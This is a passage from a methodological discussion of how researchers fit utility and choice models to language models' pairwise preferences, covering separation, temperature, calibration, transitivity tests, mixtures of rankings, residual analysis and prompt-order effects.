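Language models often give the same answer every time, which makes predictions accurate but leaves the scale of the utilities poorly determined. If all 20 answers favour the kayak, the probability of that result is 87% under a Bradley–Terry gap of 5 and 99.9% under a gap of 10, so it is hard to tell the two gaps apart from 20 answers, even though one is twice the other.

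The problem is worse if a language model follows one ranking without exception. Widening the gaps between the estimated utilities then always improves the likelihood, so there is no finite best estimate, a situation statisticians call *perfect separation*. This happened when Reusens and colleagues told Gemini that the user was a student travelling on a tight budget. Gemini always took the cheaper room, and the fit had no solution. When they described a business traveller whose company was paying, the fit implied that Gemini would pay HK$92,562 a night for access to the hotel club, compared with HK$849 without that description. No room in the study cost more than HK$3,200. The estimate was probably so high because price hardly affected the choices. The implied amount is a feature's weight divided by the weight on price, so it grows without limit as the weight on price approaches zero.

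Marks and Vollberg do not interpret some parameters when a fit's accuracy reaches 98%. One of these measures how much more losses count than equal gains. For GPT-5 nano in the stock-trading task, the estimate was 1.106, with a narrow interval from 1.101 to 1.115, and the fit predicted every choice correctly. But GPT-5 nano never took a gamble whose gain equalled its loss, and any value slightly above 1 would produce that behaviour. So the narrow interval mostly reflects the rule the model followed, not a measured degree of loss aversion.

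A fit can sometimes estimate a large gap in utility by adding up smaller gaps between intermediate outcomes, where the answers are more mixed. The adaptive search in *Utility Engineering* helps by selecting close pairs. But this assumes that the gaps add up as the formula requires, which is part of what calibration should test.

Researchers often deal with separation through *regularisation*, a penalty on large utilities that keeps the estimates finite. The refits in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* subtract 0.005 times the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood, with one score fixed at zero. For two outcomes and 20 identical answers, this penalty gives a gap of about 5.8 between the scores. Making the penalty ten times larger reduces the gap to 3.9, while collecting 200 identical answers with the original penalty raises it to 7.8. The language model behaves the same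 way in all three cases. For very one-sided choices, then, the size of the gap may depend more on the researcher's settings than on the model.

### Temperature and token probabilities

The noise in a language model's answers is also partly a setting. Before choosing the next *token* (a word or part of a word), the model computes a score for every candidate, called a *logit*. The software divides the logits by the temperature τ and converts them to probabilities. For the answers A and B:

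log-odds of A over B = (logit of A − logit of B) / τ

If a model answers "A" 70% of the time at temperature 1, it will answer "A" 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 60% of the time at temperature 2. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that temperature sampling is mathematically identical to a standard random utility model, with the logits as utilities and the temperature as the scale of the noise. Lowering the temperature therefore makes preferences look stronger without any change to the language model.

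Mazeika and colleagues checked whether temperature affected their results and found correlations above 0.99 between the mean utilities at different settings. This is good evidence that the order and relative spacing of the utilities are stable, but it doesn't show that their scale is, because a correlation stays the same if every utility doubles. For the same reason, it is risky to compare how strong different models' preferences are, especially when researchers do not control the temperature. Marks and Vollberg requested a temperature of 0.5 throughout, but some of their models accept only a fixed setting, and the service they used didn't report which temperature it applied.

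At temperature 0, a language model's repeated answers hardly vary, so a prediction of 70% can only mean that, across many pairs with a similar utility gap, the model chooses the higher-utility option 70% of the time. It can't describe how often the model will change its answer to the same pair. The remaining "noise" comes from factors the choice model leaves out.

Researchers can use logits, where available, instead of repeated answers. A model that picks the kayak with a probability of 97% will give 20 identical answers about 54% of the time, and one with a probability of 99.9% will do so about 98% of the time. Sampling therefore often fails to distinguish the two, but researchers can calculate their log-odds, 3.5 and 6.9, from the logits of a single run. *Who can we trust?* (2026) distinguishes a "hard" Bradley–Terry model, which uses only wins and losses, from a "soft" one, which uses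 the probabilities. If researchers round a 70% preference to a win before fitting, they lose the information that determines the gap in utility. Mazeika and colleagues avoid this by fitting to choice frequencies, so their data could support a calibration test.

Token probabilities have problems too. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk, and computed six indices from the probabilities. Three of these, *transitivity*, *monotonicity* and *continuity*, test only the order of the options. Monotonicity requires the model to favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and continuity requires its preference to pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves. The other three depend on the size of the probabilities. *Completeness* is the share of probability on the permitted answer letters.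 *Reflexivity* is high if two identical portfolios get equal probabilities, and *independence of irrelevant alternatives* is high if adding a worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged.

The table shows four of the indices for selected models. The last column is the fitted scale, which measures how strongly a difference in value affects the log-odds.

| Model | Monotonicity | Transitivity | Reflexivity | Independence | Scale |
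|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.482 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.381 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.393 |

The preference order was very stable, but the strength of preference was not. An independence index of 0.122 corresponds to a roughly 15-fold change in the odds. This could turn an even choice into a 94% preference, but it would only reduce a 99.9% preference to about 98.5%. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the instability shows only near indifference. Measuring accuracy on random pairs would mostly fail to detect it.

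The reflexivity scores are low because several models put almost all the probability on one letter when offered two identical portfolios. A high token probability in a single prompt is therefore not proof of a strong preference. Buchanan and Foster correct for this letter bias by swapping the options and averaging the two log-odds, which cancels any constant preference for one letter.

However, the indices exaggerate some differences between models. Reflexivity and independence both fall when a model's logits are more spread out, and the open-weight models with the largest scales tend to have the lowest independence scores. Gemma 4's scale is almost 40 times that of Llama 3.1 8B, so the same disturbance in value would change Gemma 4's log-odds far more.

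### What a study should report

No Thurstonian study of language models' values appears to have published a reliability diagram. Mazeika and colleagues and *How AI Systems Think About Education* judge their fits by accuracy, as does *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, which sets a threshold of 85%. Chawla and colleagues use squared error to compare one ordering with several. Most of these studies already have the data, so reporting basic calibration results would take very little work.

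A study should first report log loss on single answers, next to the log loss of a base rate. If the study uses only one presentation order, the base rate should reflect any preference the model has for an option's position. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), which infers a language model's priorities for running a hospital emergency department, uses presentation order alone as its benchmark. If the study averages both orders, the base rate is one half, and its log loss of 0.69 is easy to beat.

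A harder baseline would keep the fitted order but give every predicted winner the same probability. If predicted winners received 90% of the answers in the fitting data, this baseline would predict 90% for every pair, and its log loss would be about 0.33 if the rate were the same in the held-out data. It has the same accuracy as the full fit but ignores the size of the gaps between utilities. If the full fit doesn't have a lower log loss, there is little reason to interpret those gaps.

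Second, the predicted probabilities must be calibrated at each size of utility gap, because errors at different sizes can cancel out in an overall average. In a Thurstonian model, the relevant gap is the difference in means divided by the combined standard deviation. Suppose that half of a fit's predictions are 60% and half are 95%, but the favoured options win 75% and 80% of the time, respectively. The average prediction and the average win rate are both 77.5%, yet the fit understates the small gaps and overstates the large ones. This error would distort exchange rates.

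Both measures should use held-out pairs drawn at random. The adaptive search concentrates on pairs with similar utilities, so a fit could be well calibrated on the pairs used for fitting and still be wrong about pairs whose utilities are far apart. Error bars should account for each outcome appearing in many pairs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* does this for its decisiveness measure by resampling 1,000 times, by outcome rather than by individual answer, and refitting the utilities each time.

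Researchers could also compare the fitted utilities' predictions with predictions based on the language model's own earlier answers to the same questions. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses a similar test for rankings produced by AI judges. It measures the held-out log loss of a Bradley–Terry model and subtracts that of a table of past win rates for each pair. For utilities, researchers would ask the held-out questions twice and use the first set of answers to predict the second, with a small adjustment so that 20 identical answers don't become a prediction of 100%. If the first set of answers predicts the second better than the fitted utilities do, the choice rates contain stable patterns that one score per outcome doesn't capture.

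## Transitivity violations and other patterns in the errors

A fit's errors may come from noise or from the chooser having no single order of outcomes. Average scores don't separate these cases well. Suppose a chooser sorts 30 outcomes into ten levels of three and always prefers an outcome from a higher level to one from a lower level, but the three outcomes within each level form a cycle. At one level, for example, the chooser always takes the kayak over the horse, the horse over the mug and the mug over the kayak.

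These outcomes form 4,060 triads, of which ten (0.25%) are cyclic. They also form 435 pairs, of which 405 cross levels. A researcher who leaves out each pair in turn and fits a ranking to the other 434 will predict all 405 cross-level choices correctly and the other 30 incorrectly, for a held-out accuracy of 93.1%. *Utility Engineering* reports an accuracy of 92.0% for GPT-4o and cycle rates below 1% for the largest models it tested. This chooser looks about as coherent on both measures, even though all 30 outcomes belong to cycles.

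The ranking gets the other 30 pairs wrong every time. When the researcher leaves out the comparison between the kayak and the horse, the data still contain the horse's win over the mug and the mug's win over the kayak, so the fit ranks the horse above the kayak, but the chooser picks the kayak. Accuracy far below 50% on the closest pairs is therefore a sign of stable cycles, because a chooser who was undecided on those pairs would give about 50%.

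Such cycles are even harder to detect in longer lists. With 501 outcomes in 167 levels, held-out accuracy would be 99.6%, and only about one triad in 125,000 would be cyclic.

The cycle rate mostly reflects a different kind of error, upsets between outcomes that are far apart in the ranking. Suppose the chooser follows a strict ranking of the 30 outcomes, except that it picks the bottom outcome over the top one. Each of the 28 outcomes in between then forms a cycle with those two, so the cycle rate is 0.69%, nearly three times as high as before, although a ranking would predict about 99% of held-out pairs. In general, an upset between two outcomes k places apart in an otherwise perfect ranking creates k − 1 cyclic triads, so one wide upset can create more cycles than many narrow ones.

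### Three strengths of transitivity

When answers vary, a cycle among a few of them proves little, so researchers state transitivity in terms of choice rates. Let p(x, y) be the probability of choosing x over y, and suppose that p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least one half. The three usual conditions are:

- *weak stochastic transitivity*: p(x, z) ≥ 1/2
- *moderate stochastic transitivity*: p(x, z) ≥ the smaller of p(x, y) and p(y, z)
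- *strong stochastic transitivity*: p(x, z) ≥ the larger of p(x, y) and p(y, z)

If the kayak beats the horse 70% of the time and the horse beats the mug 80% of the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires the kayak to beat the mug at least 50% of the time. The moderate form requires at least 70%, and the strong form at least 80%. The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1969 that inconsistency alone could not account for violations of the weak form.

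The weak form is very permissive. It would allow A to be chosen over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% of the time, and A over C only 51% of the time. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) measures how much more the moderate form excludes by counting the ways to order all the choice rates from highest to lowest. The moderate form permits two-thirds of the orderings that the weak form does when there are three options, and fewer than one in 17 when there are five.

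The strong form often fails for people and animals. In one experiment that He and Natenzon describe, female túngara frogs chose between the calls of three males. They chose call B over A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%, but B over C in only 69%. That last rate is too low for the strong form, which requires at least 84%, but it satisfies the moderate form, which requires only 63%.

An example from the statistician L. J. Savage shows how such failures can be reasonable. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child always chooses the same bicycle with a bell over the plain one, but still can't decide between the bicycle with the bell and the pony. Under the strong form, the child would have to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time. A violation of the strong form may therefore only mean that some pairs are harder to compare than others.

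### What each choice model implies

The strong form holds in any model where the choice rate depends only on the utility gap, so that p(x, y) = F(u(x) − u(y)) for some increasing function F with F(0) = 1/2. If x beats y and y beats z at least half the time, then u(x) ≥ u(y) ≥ u(z). The gap between x and z is then at least as wide as each of the other two gaps, so p(x, z) is at least as high as both p(x, y) and p(y, z). The Bradley–Terry model and the Thurstonian model with equal variances are both models of this kind.

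The Bradley–Terry model also implies a *product rule*:

p(x, y) · p(y, z) · p(z, x) = p(x, z) · p(z, y) · p(y, x)

If the chooser picks once from each pair, a cycle is equally likely in either direction, because the log-odds are differences between scores and so sum to zero around any triangle.

The Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each outcome, which Mazeika and colleagues use, implies only the moderate form. Take three outcomes with means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. The model's formula gives:

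- p(x, y) = Φ(1 / √9.01) ≈ 0.63
- p(y, z) = Φ(1 / √0.02) ≈ 1
- p(x, z) = Φ(2 / √9.01) ≈ 0.75

The strong form would require x to beat z almost every time. But x actually beats z only 75% of the time, even though the chooser's mean utilities have a single order and the noise is independent. The utility of x varies so much that x often loses even to z.

The moderate form still holds, by an argument that He and Natenzon credit to Halff (1976). Write d(x, y) for √(σx² + σy²), the combined standard deviation, and s(x, y) for the difference in means divided by d(x, y), so that p(x, y) = Φ(s(x, y)). Let m be the smaller of s(x, y) and s(y, z), both of which are at least zero. Then:

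μx − μz = s(x, y) · d(x, y) + s(y, z) · d(y, z) ≥ m · (d(x, y) + d(y, z)) ≥ m · d(x, z)

The last step holds because these combined standard deviations satisfy the triangle inequality. Dividing by d(x, z) gives s(x, z) ≥ m, which is the moderate form.

He and Natenzon prove a converse for a broader class of *moderate utility models*, which replace the combined standard deviation with any measure of distance between two options. These models can fit any moderately transitive choice rates. The Thurstonian model with independent noise can't, because it has one variance per outcome rather than one distance per pair. It can fit the child's choices by giving the pony a large variance. But if the child would also always take a pony with a better saddle over the plain pony, the utility gap between the ponies must be much larger than the plain pony's variation. That would put the saddled pony far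 above the bicycles as well, so the fitted model would no longer show the child hesitating between them.

If the chooser instead draws a complete ranking at random for each choice, even the weak form can fail. Suppose the chooser uses each of the rankings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y a third of the time. Then x is chosen over y, y over z, and z over x, each two-thirds of the time. The choice rates form a cycle even though every choice follows a transitive ranking. Tversky's remark must therefore be qualified, because shifting between orders can also break the weak form.

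| Model | Strongest of the three conditions it implies | A further restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Strong | The product rule |
| Thurstonian, equal variances | Strong | Rates depend only on the utility gap |
| Thurstonian, separate variances | Moderate | One variance per outcome, whatever the alternative |
| Mixture of rankings | None | p(x, z) ≥ p(x, y) + p(y, z) − 1 |

Held-out accuracy can't distinguish the first three models in the table, because in all of them the option with the higher utility is chosen at least half the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, notes that this is true even of models that imply only the weak form.

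### Violations beyond sampling noise

Chawla and colleagues tested the strong form on their seven models' answers in four tasks: comparing city populations, comparing half-lives, choosing whom to sacrifice when a car is out of control, and judging which of two jokes was funnier. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked about every pair in both orders with four wordings.

They measure violations by the average shortfall from the strong form. They first rank the items by *Borda count*, an item's average win rate against all the others. For every three items ranked in the order i, j, k, the shortfall is the larger of p(i, j) and p(j, k), minus p(i, k), or zero if this is negative. A shortfall of 0.10 means that i beat k ten percentage points less often than the strong form requires.

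Sampling noise alone would produce some shortfalls, so they built a null model to estimate how many. They fitted an increasing curve that converts the difference between two Borda counts into a win rate, which is one half when the counts are equal. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve, each with as many answers per pair as the real data, and recalculated the average shortfall for each set. The null model has a single order and satisfies the strong form, so any shortfalls in the simulated answers come from sampling.

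The real shortfalls were larger than the null model's in nearly all cases. This was also true when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and presentation order separately, so pooling the prompts can't explain the whole effect. The excess over the null model ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B's comparisons of cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B's moral choices, with a median of about 3 points. The smallest excess is statistically detectable but negligible in practice.

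The null model is only approximate. Borda counts bunch together at the top and bottom of a list, so the same utility gap can correspond to different Borda gaps, and the simulation may use the wrong amount of noise for some pairs. This error could affect the smallest results but is unlikely to explain an excess of several points.

It is harder to say which models the violations rule out. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong transitivity, and they name the model of Mazeika and colleagues as one of the single-scale models under test. This is true if every outcome has the same noise distribution, as they assume. In machine learning, "Thurstone" often means that version. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), for example, defines the Thurstone model with a fixed normal curve applied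 to the utility gap and lists it under strong transitivity. But the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted has a separate variance for each outcome, so it can violate strong transitivity. In the numerical example above, it has a shortfall of 25 points, far larger than any of the average excesses.

The results therefore count against models with equal noise, but not yet against a single order with unequal noise. A direct test would fit the Thurstonian model with separate variances, simulate answers from it and compare their shortfalls with those in the real answers. Researchers could also look for violations of the moderate form of transitivity that are too large to be sampling noise, which would rule out that model whatever its variances. Reliable violations of the weak form would rule out every model that gives each option one score and has the higher score win more often.

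At least one of the published examples is of this last kind. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. If those rates are accurate, no single ranking can fit all three. But 50 items form 19,600 triads, and some will be cyclic by chance, so one selected example can't replace a test of the weak form across all the triads.

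The published results also contain a column labelled "MST". This stands for a multiplicative condition, apparently the product rule, though readers could easily take it to mean moderate stochastic transitivity. The product rule is stricter than strong stochastic transitivity, so violating it is weaker evidence against a common order than violating the moderate form would be.

### Several orderings in one model

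In the mixture model that Chawla and colleagues fitted, the chooser first picks ranking k with probability πk. With probability αk it then tosses a coin, and otherwise it follows a Bradley–Terry model with that ranking's scores. Averaging over the rankings and coin tosses gives:

p(x, y) = Σ πk · [αk/2 + (1 − αk) · σ(θxk − θyk)]

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. The fit allows up to five rankings and tends to use no more than it needs.

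To check for overfitting, the researchers divided the pairs into five groups, held out one group at a time and measured the squared error of the predicted rates. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral choices.

But both baselines with a single preference order were Bradley–Terry models, one with added coin tosses. The comparison did not include a Thurstonian model with separate variances, so part of the gain might come from unequal noise. The main data also pool different wordings and presentation orders, which can create a mixture of preference orders even if the language model follows only one for each prompt.

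The number of rankings is also a poor predictor of the size of the violations. One ranking was enough for OLMo 3 7B's answers about half-lives, but their median excess shortfall within fixed prompts was 7.7 points. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to the same questions needed about four rankings, but their excess was only 2.1 points. The fitted mixture did not explain OLMo's violations by adding rankings. Unequal noise is one possible cause of those violations.

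There is another reason to be cautious about the largest counts. Describing DeepSeek-R1's moral choices took an effective 4.9 rankings, close to the limit of five. When Chawla and colleagues tested their method on artificial data generated from five known rankings, it recovered the dominant rankings well but the minor ones less accurately.

A mixture is easiest to interpret when the choices come from many people. In the human answers to the moral dilemmas, the largest component (59% weight) corresponded to protecting children and pregnant women, and a second (26%) to protecting doctors and executives at the expense of those groups. Different people plausibly hold these views. For a single language model, the components may reflect different values, but in the factual tasks they look more like inconsistent mistakes about particular items.

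### Seven moral principles

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. They avoided sampling noise by reading the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly. Each situation violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care. In one pair, a student copies a classmate's exam answers and a boy throws rocks at cows.

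The researchers used six groups of seven situations, from the most to the least severe, with 21 pairs in each group. They presented each group in both orders to each of the five models, which gave 60 *choice sets*, and checked each set against three conditions. A set fits a single order if some ranking matches the model's choices at least half the time on every pair. It fits decisively if the ranking matches at least 90% of the time on every pair. It fits a mixture if some weighted combination of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces all 21 choice probabilities.

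Of the 60 sets, 36 (60%) fitted a single order, 8 (13%) did so decisively, and 13 (22%) fitted a mixture. The last column of the table counts the cyclic triads that the authors list for the sets that failed the single-order test. Each model's 12 sets contain 420 triads in total.

| Model | Single order (of 12) | Decisive (of 12) | Mixture (of 12) | Cyclic triads (of 420) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
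| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Of the 60 sets, 24 failed the single-order test, but only 39 of all 2,100 triads (1.9%) were cyclic, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Fifteen of the 24 failing sets had just one cyclic triad out of 35. How common intransitivity appears therefore depends on whether one counts sets or triads.

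A 60% pass rate is impressive for a set of seven, because only 0.24% of sets would fit a ranking if a coin toss decided each of the 21 pairs. But reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the list of violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one group, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven in one presentation order and as the second least bad in the other. All five models ran without reasoning, so these results may not apply to answers given after deliberation.

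### Why the studies differ on mixtures

Chawla and colleagues find that mixtures of rankings often predict choices better than a single ranking, while Wasson and colleagues find that most choice sets don't fit any mixture. These findings are compatible because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without reproducing the data exactly.

The exact mixture test is strict when answers are confident. If x ranks above y in 99% of the rankings a chooser draws, and y ranks above z in 99%, then at least 98% of the rankings must have both, and those rankings also put x above z. Rates of 99%, 99% and 95% therefore fail the test, although they decisively fit a single order and a mixture with rates of 98%, 98% and 96% is only one percentage point away from each. Llama 4's only decisive set did fail the test. The paper leaves the test's numerical tolerance blank, so readers can't tell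 how small a discrepancy counts as a failure.

The single-order test is much more lenient because it restricts only which side of one half each choice rate falls on. Rates of 100%, 100% and 50% pass it, but no mixture can produce them. Rates of 60%, 60% and 40% fit a mixture but fail the single-order test. The 60% and 22% pass rates therefore don't mean that one ranking explains the choices better than several do.

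The mixture result also matters for fitted utilities. Each time a Thurstonian chooser draws a utility for every outcome, the draws put the outcomes in some order. The Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry models are thus special kinds of mixture, and so is the model of Chawla and colleagues. If no mixture reproduces a choice set exactly, none of these models does either. The 47 failures are therefore evidence against an exact utility model with independent noise as much as against a collection of competing values.

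The two teams could settle much of the disagreement by analysing the same answers. The most useful figures would be the distance between each choice set and the nearest mixture, and the held-out error of a mixture compared with that of a Thurstonian model with separate variances.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers shows how much the statistical standard matters. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on five sets of five gambles. Three of the sets came from Tversky's work on intransitive choice. In a typical one of these, the gambles range from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. A chooser may ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize each time, but prefer the last gamble to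 the first because its odds are noticeably better, which produces a cycle.

The researchers wrote each choice in six formats and collected 20 answers per pair. For every model, set and format, they calculated two *Bayes factors*, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. One compared weak stochastic transitivity with unrestricted choice rates, and the other compared a mixture of rankings with unrestricted rates. Of the 600 factors, only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, ten against the mixture and one against weak transitivity. All 11 came from models with chat or instruction training, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

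The mixture did well here, partly because the test allowed for sampling error in 20 answers. The result is also weaker evidence of orderly preferences than it looks, because transitivity can hold when a model has hardly any preferences. A model that answered at random, for example, would choose each gamble half the time, which violates neither condition.

Standard significance tests usually assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small study may find no violation merely because it has too few answers. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) describes a test that instead assumes the weak form fails somewhere and rejects this only if the data are far enough from a cycle in every triad. With 20 answers per pair, a triad would pass only if its top outcome beat its bottom outcome at least 15 times and the other two comparisons were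 also fairly clear.

Three nearly tied outcomes anywhere on a list would prevent a positive result, so a list of 500 outcomes is unlikely to pass. The test also needs answers for every pair. Toyoda leaves incomplete designs, and a similar test for the strong form, to future work.

### Reading the residuals

Researchers can learn a lot from a fit's errors even when they can't prove transitivity. The *residual* for a pair is the observed choice frequency minus the predicted one. If a fit predicts that the model will choose the kayak over the horse 70% of the time, and the model chooses the kayak in 11 of 20 answers, the residual is −15 percentage points. At a rate of 70%, sampling noise in 20 answers has a standard deviation of about 10 points, so this residual is unremarkable.

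Errors at near-ties are normal. If the true rate of choosing the more popular outcome is 55%, the other outcome will win the majority of 20 answers about a quarter of the time, even if the fit is perfect. Across a wide utility gap, where the true rate might be 95%, the less popular outcome would win a majority in fewer than one in a billion pairs. Even a 14–6 split in favour of the more popular outcome would be about five standard deviations below the prediction. One such result may come from a mistake in the data, such as swapped labels, but several would mean that the utilities or the assumed noise are wrong.

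Sometimes most of the errors involve one outcome. In the city comparisons, DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about Denver, the 19th largest city in the US, were unusually inconsistent. Two of the fitted rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, placed it third, and the dominant one placed it 41st. About 13.8% of the triads containing Denver violated the strong form, compared with an average of 5.7%. (Elsewhere, Chawla and colleagues give an overall violation rate of 42% for the same model and task, without explaining the difference.)

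Residuals for such an outcome have a recognisable pattern. Suppose a model ranks Denver third 40% of the time and 41st the rest of the time. Denver will then win about 40% of its comparisons with any city that the model consistently ranks between those positions, whether that city is large or small. A Bradley–Terry fit has to give Denver one position, so it predicts too few wins against large cities and too many against small ones. A Thurstonian fit can reduce these errors by giving Denver a large variance. The outcomes with the largest fitted variances are therefore worth checking, because some may have two distinct interpretations rather than one uncertain value.

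Errors can also form blocks that depend on the categories of the two outcomes. With two categories, such as money and politics, the fit can usually remove an average error by shifting all the utilities in one of them, but with three categories that may be impossible. If money beats policies 60% of the time, policies beat animals 60% of the time and animals beat money 60% of the time, the best single scale gives all three the same average utility, leaving residuals of about 10 points in every block. Averaging the residuals in a block reveals such a pattern even when no single pair stands out. For 25 pairs with 20 answers each, the average has a standard error of roughly two points. But the 30 categories behind *Utility Engineering* form 435 cross-category blocks, so a test set of 1,000 pairs would leave about two pairs in each, and researchers would need more answers or broader categories.

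Choices like Savage's between bicycles and ponies would produce a different kind of block in the errors. The fitted probabilities would be too close to 50% for choices within a category or too far from 50% for choices between categories. Correlated noise, which lets the utilities of similar outcomes rise and fall together, might then describe the choices better than independent noise or several rankings.

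The clearest warning sign is a fitted utility ranking that reverses an obvious order. Someone who reran experiments from *Utility Engineering* reported in a forum comment that the fitted utilities sometimes ranked receiving $600,000 above receiving $800,000. The commenter suspected estimation error rather than a real preference for less money. Asking the language model to choose between the two sums would test this. If it chooses $800,000, the fit is wrong about that pair, and the error may distort the utilities of other outcomes that the model compared with only one of the sums.

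A list with amounts of money or numbers of lives contains many such pairs, so researchers can count the reversals without collecting more answers. They could also constrain the fit to follow these orders, as the commenter suggested, but should first check that the model's choices follow them. Otherwise the constraint would hide any real oddity in those choices.

### Local and global cycles

*HodgeRank*, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2011, separates the part of the data that fits one scale from two kinds of inconsistency. The method starts with a signed measure of how strongly x beats y, such as the log-odds Y(x, y), and finds the scores s that minimise:

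Σ [Y(x, y) − (s(x) − s(y))]²

The sum is over the pairs the researchers compared. The method divides what the scores don't explain into *local* cycles, which can be built from triangles of compared outcomes, and *global* cycles, which can't. The scores and the two kinds of cycle are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the total and each accounts for a definite share of the variation.

Suppose that x beats y and y beats z with log-odds of 1, or about 73% of the time, but x beats z with log-odds of only 0.5, or 62% of the time. The least-squares scores for x, y and z are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which give predicted log-odds of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Each prediction is off by 0.5, and the errors all have the same sign when the pairs are taken in the order x over y, y over z, z over x. This pattern is called a local cycle. The squared errors add up to 0.75, and the squared log-odds add up to 2.25,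 so a third of the variation doesn't fit the scale, even though the scale predicts every winner correctly.

In a hypothetical global cycle of four outcomes, the kayak beats the horse, the horse beats the mug, the mug beats the money and the money beats the kayak, each with log-odds of 1, and nobody has asked about the other two pairs. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so they explain none of these preferences. But a search for cyclic triads finds no triads to test, because no three outcomes have all been compared with one another.

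Asking about the kayak and the mug would split the ring into two triangles. Let t be the log-odds of the kayak beating the mug. The log-odds around the two triangles add up to 2 − t and 2 + t, which cannot both be zero, so at least one triangle is inconsistent. If researchers compare every pair, all inconsistency is local. Whether a cycle counts as global therefore depends partly on which pairs they compared.

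Jiang and colleagues interpret local and global inconsistency differently. If the inconsistency is mainly local, the order of close neighbours may be unreliable while the broad ranking is still useful, as in the 30-outcome example. If a large part is global, the overall ranking is in doubt.

Global cycles could matter for *Utility Engineering* because Mazeika and colleagues compared only about 7% of the possible pairs. The 8,965 pairs they compared among 500 outcomes contain 8,466 independent cycles. Randomly chosen pairs would form only about 7,700 complete triangles, so a check of triangles alone would miss several hundred independent cycles. The adaptive search probably produced more triangles because it favoured outcomes with similar utilities, but we would need the list of comparisons to know whether those triangles cover the remaining cycles.

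Log-odds are infinite when all 20 answers agree. Scoring each pair as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss avoids this, but it makes even a perfect ranking look inconsistent, because the steps from x to y and from y to z add up to 2 while the direct comparison of x with z gives 1. Unequal variances can also produce residual cycles on the log-odds scale, as in the example with rates of 63%, 100% and 75%. The sizes of the local and global parts are therefore most informative when compared with the same figures for answers simulated from the fitted Thurstonian model.

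## How averaging over prompts changes the apparent fit

The choice frequencies in these studies are averages over several versions of the same question, and averaging can hide contradictions before anyone fits a utility. For example, a language model that always answers "A" when asked to choose between the kayak and the horse picks the kayak every time in one order and the horse every time in the other. These answers contradict each other, but the utility model is fitted only to their average, one half, which looks like an ordinary tie.

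Let d be the log-odds by which the language model favours the kayak on its merits, and let b be an extra push towards whichever option comes first. Then:

pooled rate = ½ · [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)]

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. If the push is the same in both orders, the pooled rate is above one half exactly when d is above zero, so averaging finds the right winner. But it can badly understate the preference. With d = 1 and no push, the kayak wins 73% of the time. With a push of 5, it wins 99.8% of the time when it comes first and 1.8% when it comes second, for a pooled rate of 50.8%. Averaging the two log-odds instead, as Buchanan and Foster do, would recover d = 1.

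*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines how often language models choose a text written by a language model over a rival text. The order of the texts decided the choice on between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. For Llama 3.1 70B, order decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own product descriptions, but only 26% of those involving other models' descriptions. In the pooled data, the model therefore seemed to favour its own descriptions much less than other models' descriptions. The difference almost disappeared among items where it chose the same text in both orders.

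### The argument that "always A" means indifference

Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects reflect indifference rather than a defect in the preferences. In their view, a model forced to answer "A" or "B" has learned to express indifference by sticking to one letter. In their examples of pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o tends to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B".

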